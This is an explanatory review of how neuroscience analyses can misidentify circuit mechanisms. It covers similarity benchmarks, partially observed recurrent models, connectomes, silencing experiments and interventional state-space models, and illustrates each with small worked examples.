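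The analysis of influences between regions used Granger causality, which counts one signal as influencing another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

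The six components came closer to showing how the chip works. One followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But the test favored the method. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could compare the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Someone studying a brain has no such list, so the same components would be much harder to interpret.

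Neurons are noisy, vary in type and have far more inputs than a chip's transistors. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse. It is small and deterministic, and an experimenter can record or change any part of it.

This reply works better for some analyses than for others. Most brains can lose a single neuron without much effect, so the results of disabling single transistors may not tell us much about brain damage. The analysis of regional averages doesn't depend on this difference. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also points out that we don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, a method shouldn't be faulted for failing to find one. But the false and missing influences would be errors by any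 standard.

Better experiments might also have worked. A whole game involves many computations, so disabling transistors while the chip repeats one known operation would reveal more about what each transistor does. Jonas and Kording accept this, but note that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that makes a brain do only one thing. They also accept that someone who already knew about adders could have looked for one in the chip.

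The study is therefore good evidence against applying standard analyses to a complicated behaviour and expecting them to reveal the mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about methods that compare explicit rival hypotheses, because it didn't test any of those methods. It also didn't score "understanding" numerically, so it can't show how close each method came.

### Can a similarity score identify the right network?

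Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks competing artificial neural networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual areas of monkeys. Researchers have used such scores to argue that the brain shares some feature of the top-ranked network, such as recurrent connections.

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found that very different networks get almost the same scores for predicting activity in a monkey's visual areas. In three of the four areas examined, the standard deviation across networks was only 0.016 to 0.023, where 1 is perfect prediction. Either the networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores can't distinguish better models from worse ones. To find out which, Han and colleagues used a network whose design they knew in place of the monkey's brain.

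They used six networks, all trained to classify photographs:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters across the whole image.
- CORnet-S is recurrent.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the image.
- MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across patches of the image and across features.

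One of the six networks replaced the brain as the target, and all six were candidates. The candidate with the same design as the target usually came from a separate training run, so its connection strengths were different. Conditions were otherwise ideal, with no noise and 3,000 recorded units in each target layer.

Han and colleagues tested two common scores. One, the linear regression score, uses an encoding model to predict each target unit's activations from those in one layer of the candidate. A layer's score is the median, across target units, of the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images. The candidate's score is that of its best layer.

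Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two layers arrange the whole set of images:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the candidate's activations and Y holds the target's. Each has one row per image and one column per unit, and each unit's mean is subtracted from its column. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both layers have the same pattern of similarities between images, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Using CKA is closely related to comparing dissimilarity matrices.

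A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose the target has one unit, which responds (1, 1, −1, −1) to four images. Candidate A has an identical unit. Candidate B has that unit and a second one, which responds (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Candidate | Regression score | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4² / (4 × 4) = 1 |
| B | 1 | (4² + 0²) / (√32 × 4) = 0.71 |

Regression can give B's extra unit a weight of zero, so, unlike CKA, it doesn't penalise a candidate for containing features that the target lacks.

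With linear regression, the correct architecture usually had the highest median score, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S a wrong one did. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, best matched CORnet-S, which does. If ResNet18 had been a brain area, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that it contained recurrent connections.

CKA ranked the right design first for every target tested, though some rivals scored nearly as high. When Han and colleagues included every unit in the target layers, the right design generally scored significantly higher than its rivals. This is encouraging for measurements that cover a whole area, but a scanner that covers every neuron still averages their activity into voxels, which Han and colleagues didn't simulate.

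They also defined an identifiability index, which measures how far the right candidate is ahead of the others:

index = (score of the right candidate − mean score of the wrong ones) / (score of the right candidate + mean score of the wrong ones)

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4 = 0.14. The index can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest. If the five wrong candidates score 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 0.57 and the index rises to 0.17.

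The index was higher for photographs and images of synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score used for the earlier visual areas. Some of this difference may come from the number of images, since there were only 135 of texture and noise but at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds. The index also tended to be higher for deeper layers.

Researchers usually want to know something broader than which exact network matches, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, and left the exact target design out of the candidates. The scores of the two classes overlapped for most layers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for 15 target layers with CKA and 10 with regression. A researcher who compared just one network from each class could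 easily have picked a pair in which the network from the wrong class scored higher.

The scores may have little room to improve. AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet from a separate training run. If even a model with the right design scores no higher than that, a high score on brain data can't show that a model shares the brain's design.

Some newer benchmarks use data from systems whose mechanism is known. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) provides simulated datasets for testing models of how neural activity changes over time, because a model can reconstruct the activity accurately without having the right dynamics. Benchmarks built on real recordings can't check a model's dynamics directly. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) point out in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* that these benchmarks can only rank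 models against one another. They recommend judging models mainly on kinds of stimuli absent from the training data, or on their predictions of the effects of perturbing the circuit.

### Recording a few neurons from a larger circuit

Researchers often fit a small recurrent model to recordings from part of a brain area, then study the fitted model to learn how the area works. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on two simulated circuits that both keep a running total of their input.

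Qian and Pehlevan's standard networks learned what is essentially a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to make up for its natural decay. In a feedforward chain, each stage passes activity to the next without sustaining its own. The chain retains information about its input only because the signal takes a long time to travel through it.

Both circuits follow the same equation:

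τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z is the neurons' activity, J holds the connections between them, u is the input and b determines which neurons receive it. The constant τ is the time over which a single neuron's activity fades. If a pattern of activity reproduces itself through the connections with strength λ (an eigenvalue of J), it fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). In the simulated line attractor, one pattern had λ = 0.999 and all the others had λ = 0.2, which gives time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ. In the chain, every λ is 0, so every time constant is τ.

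Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recordings very well. They then applied a published test for line attractors, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a system's two longest time constants and classifies the system as a line attractor if the score is above 1. Both fitted models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. The true score for the chain is log₂(τ/τ) = 0, because its two longest time constants are equal.

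Someone who had tested the method only on the line attractor would have thought it worked. Several studies have used similar models to argue that line attractors in animals' brains accumulate reward or sustain an aggressive state. These studies may be right, but if a chain would also have led them to conclude that there was a line attractor, the fitted models are weak evidence against a chain.

The mathematics is easiest to see when random noise drives the circuit and the recording is very long. Let B hold the true connections and S the covariances between neurons, with r for recorded neurons and h for hidden ones. Without a penalty on strong connections, the best-fitting connections between the recorded neurons are:

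Â = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹

The first term is the true answer. The second is the part of the input from hidden neurons that the recorded neurons' activity predicts. The fit wrongly attributes this part to connections among the recorded neurons.

Suppose we record only the last neuron in a chain. Its activity is correlated with that of the hidden neuron before it, which drives it. The formula then reduces to the covariance of the two neurons divided by the variance of the recorded one. In a chain of two neurons with equal noise, the covariance is 0.25 and the variance is 0.75 (in units of the noise), so the last neuron appears to excite itself with a strength of 1/3, even though it has no connection to itself. The table gives the result for longer chains.

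| Neurons in the chain | Apparent self-connection | Apparent time constant | True self-connection | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1τ | 0 | 1τ |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5τ | 0 | 1τ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5τ | 0 | 1τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11τ | 0 | 1τ |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 36τ | 0 | 1τ |

A longer chain produces slower activity at its end, and a model with one neuron can reproduce slow activity only if that neuron excites itself. Qian and colleagues call this self-excitation a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a synapse from a neuron onto itself). They proved that it also arises with any fixed number of recorded neurons at the end of a chain. As the hidden part gets longer, the recorded neuron next to it appears to excite itself with a strength approaching 1. One eigenvalue then approaches 1 while the others approach 0, so the fitted model looks like a line attractor.

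Recording only some of the neurons doesn't always cause this error. When the connections are symmetric, so that any two neurons affect each other equally, the fitted model can't have a time constant longer than the longest one in the true circuit. The error arises in circuits where one pattern of activity feeds another without receiving the same influence back. In nonlinear circuits of this kind, four fitting methods produced models with sustained oscillations that the true circuit didn't have. Adding units to the fitted model to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem.

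### Good predictions from the wrong connections

Recording every neuron would remove the cause of this error, but a model can still predict the data well with the wrong connections. Lueckmann and colleagues showed this with a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims to keep up with moving surroundings. They used 36 units of its visual circuit. Eight units in the early pretectum receive motion signals from the eyes, 24 in the late pretectum combine these signals, and four control swimming and turning. The late units respond to the early units and are not connected to one another.

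Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model to write programs that predict the circuit's activity from its previous state, the visual input and whether the fish is swimming. An automated search ran each program, measured its prediction error and had the language model modify promising ones, up to a limit of 500 programs. The training data came from three patterns of visual motion, with a fourth held back as a new stimulus.

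In one search, the language model received only the data format and the task. In the other, it also received a table of which early units connect to which late units, but not the strength of each connection or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The results below are for the program from each search that best predicted familiar stimuli.

| | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
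|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so both programs were nearly perfect on familiar stimuli. On the new stimulus, the program without wiring information had an error about 2,800 times as large, or 14% of the full range.

To compare connections, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every unit one step later, in each program and in the true circuit. The program without wiring information largely missed the influence of the early units on the late ones and relied instead on connections among the late units, which the true circuit doesn't have. This still predicts activity well on familiar stimuli because activity changes slowly, so a late unit's recent activity is a good guide to its current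 activity. The program with wiring information recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition from early to late units, including the relative strengths.

The programs without wiring information usually did better on the new stimulus than they appear to in the table. Among the 50 that best predicted familiar stimuli, the median error on the new stimulus was 0.008, far below 0.14. But their median error in the connections was 7.58, almost as bad as before. Testing on a new stimulus can reveal a bad model, but a model that does fairly well on one new stimulus may still have the wrong connections.

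Besides the wiring table, the second search received a description of the circuit's hierarchy, the visual input to each early unit, and the fact that swimming changes how the early units respond. Wiring data from a real brain would supply some of this but probably not all of it, so the experiment doesn't show how much a list of connections helps on its own. The simulation also had no measurement noise and no unrecorded neurons within the modelled circuit.

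In another test, Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input. It predicted the data less accurately than a simple rule that each unit's activity stays at its current level, because activity in the circuit dies away without input, but the visual stimulus kept it going in the data. Prediction error can therefore rank the correct mechanism below a rule with no mechanism when a benchmark leaves out an input.

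### Recovering a hidden state but not its dynamics

A fitted model can even contain accurate information about the hidden parts of a system and still be wrong about how they behave. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how a neuron produces a spike. Its currents depend on three hidden variables between 0 and 1, called gates. The fastest gate, m, changes as follows:

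dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ(V)

V is the voltage, m∞ is the value m moves towards at that voltage, and τ is how long m takes to get there.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings and trained models that each had several hidden variables, using the current and voltage but not the gates. After training, they fitted a decoder to estimate the gates from the hidden variables and the voltage. They then calculated how fast the decoded m changes according to the model and compared this with the rate given by the true equation.

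The table gives the results for voltage clamp, a technique in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. R² is the share of variance explained, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

| Hidden variables in the model | R² for the value of m | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The values of m look almost perfect largely because m follows the voltage so quickly that the voltage alone gives an R² of 0.976. The hidden variables still added information, removing about 67% to 77% of the remaining error. With six hidden variables, the R² for the rate of change varied widely between training runs.

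A small error in a fast variable can cause a large error in its rate of change. If the decoded m is too high by e, the equation gives a rate wrong by −e/τ. An error of 0.01 changes the rate by 0.05 per millisecond if τ is 0.2 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 if τ is 5 milliseconds. The model's own dynamics can also differ from the equation at the decoded value, and this second error may add to the first or cancel it. Two models with equally accurate values of m can therefore differ greatly in how well they capture its dynamics.

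Zang and colleagues showed that the test can be passed by starting from the true gates, re-expressed in different coordinates. The R² for the rate of change was then 0.995 or 0.970, depending on the coordinates. Larger decoders didn't close the gap for the trained models. A quite different type of model had a similar gap, with an R² of 0.993 for the value of m and 0.41 for its rate of change.

Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of a method that searches for equations, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without it. On new types of experiment, the gates could be decoded about equally well from both, with an R² of 0.74. But under voltage clamp, the version with the command predicted how fast its own variables would change with an R² of 0.63, while the version without it scored −0.12, slightly worse than guessing the mean. Checking only the gates would therefore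 have given no reason to prefer either version.

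## Adding perturbations, wiring diagrams and finer recordings

When several mechanisms fit the same recordings, researchers may need a different kind of data, rather than more careful analysis, to tell them apart. In the simulated zebrafish, for example, a model fitted to the same recorded activity came much closer to the true circuit when it also included which units connect to which. Researchers can also add finer recordings or interventions. The best choice depends on where the remaining mechanisms differ.

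### Recording every neuron

Recording single neurons avoids the averaging that makes voxels hard to interpret, but it doesn't reveal connections directly, so researchers often try to infer them from activity. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that this inference can fail even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit.

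Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits…* (2020) describes a simulated ring of neurons in which every neuron has the same pattern of connections to the others. The researchers could strengthen or weaken all the connections together without changing which neurons were connected. When the connections were strong, a wide range of methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

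The cause is a mismatch between the true circuit and the model used to analyse it. Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, which have no connection to each other. B and C will be correlated, and a good method should attribute this to their shared input. Let A's activity be 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and let B and C each respond with the square of A plus independent noise, so that on average they respond 0, 1 and 4. A linear model that predicts B from A makes these errors:

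| Activity of A | Average response of B | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | +0.33 |

The model makes the same errors for C, so C's activity helps to predict what the model gets wrong about B. If the linear model includes both A and C, it gives C an apparent influence on B of:

0.22 / (0.22 + noise variance)

With a noise variance of 0.22, the inferred influence is 0.5, although the true influence is 0. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0. A model that allowed for the squaring would give the right answer, but Das and Fiete argue that some mismatch between the model and real neurons is inevitable.

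Experimenters could briefly suppress the circuit with a simple input and record its activity while it is still far from its usual state. In simulations, simple correlations from enough data of this kind could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) adds that experimenters wouldn't have to target neurons individually, which makes the method easier to try in animals.

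Recording enough neurons is also difficult when the process being studied is slow. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model in which many fast neurons jointly carry one slow variable. If researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons, the error in the variable's estimated growth rate is proportional to the variable's timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A variable that changes ten times more slowly therefore requires 100 times as many neurons for the same accuracy. Dinc and colleagues conclude that a few thousand neurons may be enough for decoding, but predicting activity over several seconds may take millions.

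Even a complete recording of one area leaves its inputs uncertain. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model of motor cortex to recordings and found that a wide range of connection strengths reproduced the activity about equally well. The fits ranged from a model with no recurrent connections, in which the inputs supplied the whole pattern, to one in which strong connections within the area generated much of it. Recording the areas that send those inputs would probably help more than recording additional neurons in motor cortex.

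### Rats that solve one task in different ways

A better experiment can sometimes distinguish between mechanisms without better electrodes. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues played rats 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or the right and had a high or low frequency. In some blocks of trials, the rats had to choose the side that played more pulses. In others, they had to ignore the side and report whether high or low pulses were more common.

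Pagan and colleagues assumed that the rats' brains add up the evidence along a line attractor. Each pulse pushes the activity in some direction, often off the line, and the circuit then settles back onto the line at a new position. The lasting movement along the line is s · i, where i is the push and s, the selection vector, describes how the circuit turns a push into lasting movement. To solve the task, s · i must be larger when a feature matters than when it doesn't. The difference between the two contexts has three parts:

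Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

Here Δ means the difference between contexts and a bar means the average across contexts. The push can change parallel to the line attractor (∥) or at right angles to it (⊥), or the selection vector can change. The table gives an example of each, with the line attractor along the first of two coordinates.

| What the context changes | Push (relevant / irrelevant) | Selection vector (relevant / irrelevant) | Difference along the line at once | Difference after settling |
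|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, parallel to the line | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Push, at right angles | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Selection vector | (0, 1) / (0, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

All three have the same final effect, so accuracy on the task can't distinguish them. Neither can a common way of analysing the recordings, which averages trials with similar overall evidence. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks that used these solutions in various proportions, and the averaged activity of all of them looked much like the rats'. (The 1,000 networks they trained in the usual way mostly changed the selection vector, so training alone would have missed most of the possibilities.)

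The response to a single pulse was more informative. Because the pulses came at random times, Pagan and colleagues could estimate how one pulse moved the activity along the line, and how this differed between contexts. The difference appears immediately if context changes the pulse's push parallel to the line, but grows gradually in the other two solutions. In recordings of 3,495 neurons from seven rats, the difference appeared quickly in some rats and slowly in others. The speed could even differ between location and frequency within the same rat.

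This also predicts how the rats should behave. If the effect of context grows gradually, context should change the influence of early pulses more than that of late ones, because the effect has little time to develop after a pulse that comes just before the decision. If the effect is immediate, context should change both equally. Pagan and colleagues used pulses from the first half of each sound to measure the neural effect and pulses from the second half to measure the behavioural one. Across the two features in seven rats, the slopes of the two effects were negatively correlated (−0.73), as the theory predicts.

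This is good evidence that the rats differ in how they use context. But the pulse responses don't distinguish a change at right angles to the line from a change in the selection vector, because both effects develop gradually. The distinction matters for finding where the context acts, because a changed selection vector means the decision area itself works differently in the two contexts, whereas a changed push could come from a sensory area. Pagan and colleagues could not observe the selection vector directly.

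### What a wiring diagram adds

A connectome, which is a map of the synapses between neurons, can resolve some ambiguities in recordings of activity. Suppose a hidden neuron sends a recorded neuron an input of 6, which is the hidden neuron's activity times the strength of the connection. The activity could be 6 and the strength 1, or the activity could be 2 and the strength 3. If the connectome gives the strength as 3, the activity must be 2. However, a connectome doesn't show how readily each neuron responds to its inputs.

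Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this missing information matters. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, and a "student" network that had the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds) and bias (its input when nothing else is active). They adjusted these properties in the student until it matched the activity of a few recorded neurons in the teacher, then checked its predictions for the others.

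The student predicted unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones when it had the connectome, but failed without it. The number of recorded neurons needed depended not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it. A circuit of 100,000 neurons and one of 1,000 should therefore need similar numbers of recorded neurons if both produce activity with five such patterns. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record.

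Two of the teachers used real wiring from fruit flies, one from the larva's motor system and one from the adult's system for tracking head direction. But the activity in both was simulated, and the student had the right connections and kind of neuron model. Missing synapses in the connectome, or neurons that don't follow the assumed equations, could make the predictions worse.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) compared a model of this kind with real neurons. They used the measured connections among 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. They set the unknown properties of neurons and synapses by training the network to detect motion, rather than by fitting them to recordings. The network's predictions agreed with neural activity measured in 26 earlier studies.

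The model's success is impressive because it had not been trained on the recordings it predicted. But the researchers already had good reason to think that these pathways detect motion. If they had trained the network on the wrong task, its activity might have been wrong even with the correct wiring. They also found that the approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as is usual in brains.

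How closely a model has to follow the wiring depends on what the model is meant to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the number and strength of connections determine the overall response of the larval fly's network, while the exact wiring determines how the network routes inputs. A model could therefore match a measurement of total activity even if many of its individual connections were wrong.

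Partial knowledge of wiring can also help. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested how well networks fitted to ordinary recordings predicted activity on trials in which experimenters disturbed it with light. Two constraints improved the predictions most: each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. Other biological details made no significant difference or made the predictions worse.

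### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Activity and wiring show what a circuit could be doing, but an intervention can test whether the circuit depends on a particular part. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the direction. Li and colleagues (2016) silenced this area briefly during the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues use the experiment to compare three ways in which the two hemispheres might store the plan:

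| Organisation | Silence one hemisphere | Silence both |
|---|---|---|
| Each stores the plan alone, without help from the other | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each can store the plan alone and restore it in the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| The two need each other to store the plan | Neither side recovers | Neither side recovers |
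| **What happened** | **The silenced side recovered quickly** | **The activity had not recovered by the end of the delay** |

Silencing one hemisphere therefore excludes the first and third organisations in their simple forms. Silencing both excludes none of the three, since they all predict the same result, but it helps to rule out another explanation for the recovery, that a third area held an independent copy of the plan and sent it back once the silencing ended. That copy should have survived when Li and colleagues silenced both hemispheres, so the activity should have recovered then too.

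The experiment shows that something outside the silenced tissue can restore the plan, but not how, because the result is compatible with several mechanisms. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes a model in which a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, corrects errors that would affect the coming movement. This model also predicts recovery after silencing, but only for the activity patterns that matter for the movement.

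Tracking activity after a disturbance can narrow the options further. *Embodied sensorimotor control* reviews an experiment in which researchers used light to disturb the same area while mice prepared to lick left or right. The activity then either returned to the pattern for the original choice or switched to the pattern for the other. If every position along the line between the two patterns were stable, the activity should have stayed where the disturbance left it. The result therefore favours a separate stable state for each choice.

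### When silencing one area disrupts another

Recovery after silencing is easier to interpret than failure, because activity can recover only if the information survived somewhere, while a circuit can fail in many ways. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found an example in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing an area called Nif severely disrupted the birds' courtship song. Permanently destroying Nif also disrupted the song, but the birds recovered within days.

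The birds recovered their song without Nif, which suggests that Nif isn't essential for producing it. Otchy and colleagues traced the problem to HVC, a song area that receives input from Nif. Silencing Nif abruptly changed how HVC worked. After a permanent lesion, HVC's function recovered along with the song, which suggests that its neurons had adjusted to the lower input.

A simple threshold could produce this result. Suppose HVC needs 8 units of input to work and receives 4 from Nif and 6 from elsewhere. Silencing Nif reduces the total from 10 to 6, so HVC fails, even if the input from Nif contains no information about the song. If HVC's neurons become more excitable over the next few days, 6 units may be enough. An experimenter who only silenced Nif would probably conclude, wrongly, that it helps to compose the song.

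Similarly, in rats, temporarily inactivating the motor cortex impaired a learned lever-pressing skill that recovers spontaneously after permanent lesions. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the researchers first silenced the area with a drug, muscimol, then disturbed it with light instead. Both methods impaired the skill, so the impairment was not due to the drug alone.

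The later study *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used light for 200 milliseconds to disturb the connections from Nif to HVC during singing and found no detectable effect on the song. With only four birds, the null result is fairly weak evidence, but it fits the idea that HVC doesn't need moment-to-moment instructions from Nif.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter* gives the example of two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit because the other can compensate, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. Someone who tested one area at a time might conclude that neither was important. Recovery after a lesion shows that the brain can manage without an area, but the area may still have contributed before the lesion.

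The songbird result also weakens part of the evidence from mice. Silencing both hemispheres is a larger disturbance than silencing one, and it might have disrupted other areas that normally help restore the plan. If so, the failure to recover wouldn't show that the two hemispheres held the only copies. The evidence from recovery after silencing one hemisphere doesn't have this problem. Experimenters can check for such side effects by recording from connected areas during the silencing, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC.

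### What interventions can prove

Silencing experiments usually test a few mechanisms that researchers have already thought of. A more general approach is to fit a model to activity recorded during many interventions and determine which other models would fit equally well. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, hardly any other models would fit equally well.

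A state-space model treats the recorded activity y as the product of a few hidden variables x, which change over time. Leaving out the noise in the recording, the version with interventions is:

- xₜ₊₁ = m ⊙ g(xₜ) + Buₜ + noise
- yₜ = f(xₜ)

The function g describes how the hidden variables affect one another, and f turns them into recorded activity. The experimenter's stimulation is u, and B determines which variables it reaches. The symbol ⊙ means that each variable has its own multiplier, m, which is 0 if the stimulation reaches that variable and 1 otherwise. Stimulation therefore replaces a variable's normal dynamics instead of adding to them.

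Without stimulation, researchers can often mix the hidden variables and adjust f and g to compensate, much as they can mix the channels of an encoding model. Interventions limit this. Suppose the true variables are x₁ and x₂, and a rival model uses x₁ + x₂ and x₂. When the experimenter fixes x₁, it no longer depends on its past. But both variables in the rival model contain x₂, so both still depend on the past. Because the stimulation cuts neither off from its past, the rival model can't describe the experiment.

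Tolle and colleagues prove that two models that match the data perfectly can differ only in the order, scale and zero point of their hidden variables. The main assumptions are:

- No two hidden states produce the same noiseless activity, and f and g are smooth.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the stimulation, plus Gaussian noise with constant variance.
- The experimenter knows when and how strongly they stimulated, and chose this independently of the hidden state.
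- The hidden state can take any combination of values, with or without stimulation.
- For every pair of hidden variables, some stimulation reaches one but not the other.

The last condition requires few kinds of stimulation. Two are enough for four variables if one reaches the first and second variables and the other reaches the first and third. For any pair of variables, at least one kind of stimulation then reaches only one of them.

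The first condition is the most important for coarse measurements. If a voxel gives the same reading whether half its neurons fall silent or all of them halve their firing rate, and the difference matters for the computation, then two hidden states produce the same measured activity and the theorem doesn't apply. Interventions can still help if the scanner can distinguish how the two states later evolve, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

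The theorem extends earlier work, which covered only linear dynamics. Tolle and colleagues simulated three theories of decision-making, in which activity fades towards a single resting point, accumulates along a line attractor, or falls into one of two stable states. Passive recordings of the three can look identical. With interventions, the new model recovered all three dynamics, at least in its best training runs. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two stable states of the third into one. Interventions therefore can't compensate for a model that can't represent the true mechanism.

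Tolle and colleagues also used their model to predict how macaque and human brains would respond to electrical stimulation not included in the training data. This is a useful test of prediction, but nobody knows the true hidden variables in these brains. Electrical pulses may add to ongoing activity instead of replacing it, or spread to areas the experimenter didn't intend to reach, as in the songbirds. In either case, the proof might not hold.

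Experimenters must also choose which interventions to use, since trying every combination would take too long. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, simulated 100 neurons driven by three hidden variables. Some of the circuits had strongly one-way connections, like the feedforward chains that a fitted model can mistake for line attractors. For these circuits, 19 stimulations, each chosen based on the results so far, recovered the hidden dynamics as accurately as 1,000 random ones.

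The method that best identified the hidden dynamics needed about 193 stimulations to estimate the connections among all 100 neurons to a set accuracy, while a method designed for the whole network needed 74. Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to identify before they choose the stimulations. The simulated circuits were linear, unlike real ones.

### What learning reveals

Two circuits can have different connections but identical activity, even when an experimenter disturbs their input. Ger and Barak (2026) found in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* that such circuits may still differ in how they learn.

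A very small network shows why. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its output is abx. One network has a = 1 and b = 4, while another has a = 2 and b = 2. Both multiply the input by 4. Now suppose they learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Changing a affects the output in proportion to b, and changing b affects it in proportion to a, so the product ab initially changes at a rate proportional to a² + b²:

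- first network: 1² + 4² = 17
- second network: 2² + 2² = 8

The first network starts learning about twice as fast, although the two gave the same outputs beforehand. Someone who could record the middle stage would see a difference without any learning. But Ger and Barak built networks whose internal activity was also indistinguishable, so recording it would not help.

Ger and Barak's simplest networks have one set of input weights, one set of output weights and two sets that together define the recurrent connections. They proved that four numbers, each measuring how much two of these sets overlap, determine everything the network does before it learns. Six other numbers affect only how it learns. Two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in some of the other six produced the same activity and output, even with noisy input. When both began to learn a new task, one improved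 steadily while the other got stuck for a while.

Experimenters could watch an animal learn without silencing or stimulating any neurons, but interpreting the results requires knowing the learning rule. In the simulations, both networks used gradient descent. Two animals that learn at different speeds may differ in their connections, in the rules that change their synapses, or both.

### Choosing what to add

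The table lists what each kind of evidence can settle in favourable conditions.

| Evidence | Ambiguity removed | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of single neurons | Which cells were active, and when | Which connections or outside inputs caused the activity |
| Responses to randomly timed pulses | Whether context acts at once or gradually | Whether a gradual effect starts in the inputs or in the decision area |
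| Wiring diagram | Which neurons can influence each other directly | How each neuron responds to its inputs |
| Temporary silencing | If activity recovers, whether something else can restore it | If activity fails, whether the silenced area or a connected one is responsible |
| Permanent lesion | Whether the brain can eventually manage without the area | What the area did before the lesion |
| Many targeted interventions with a state-space model | Which mixtures of the hidden variables are the true ones | Their order, scale and zero point, and which cells produce them |
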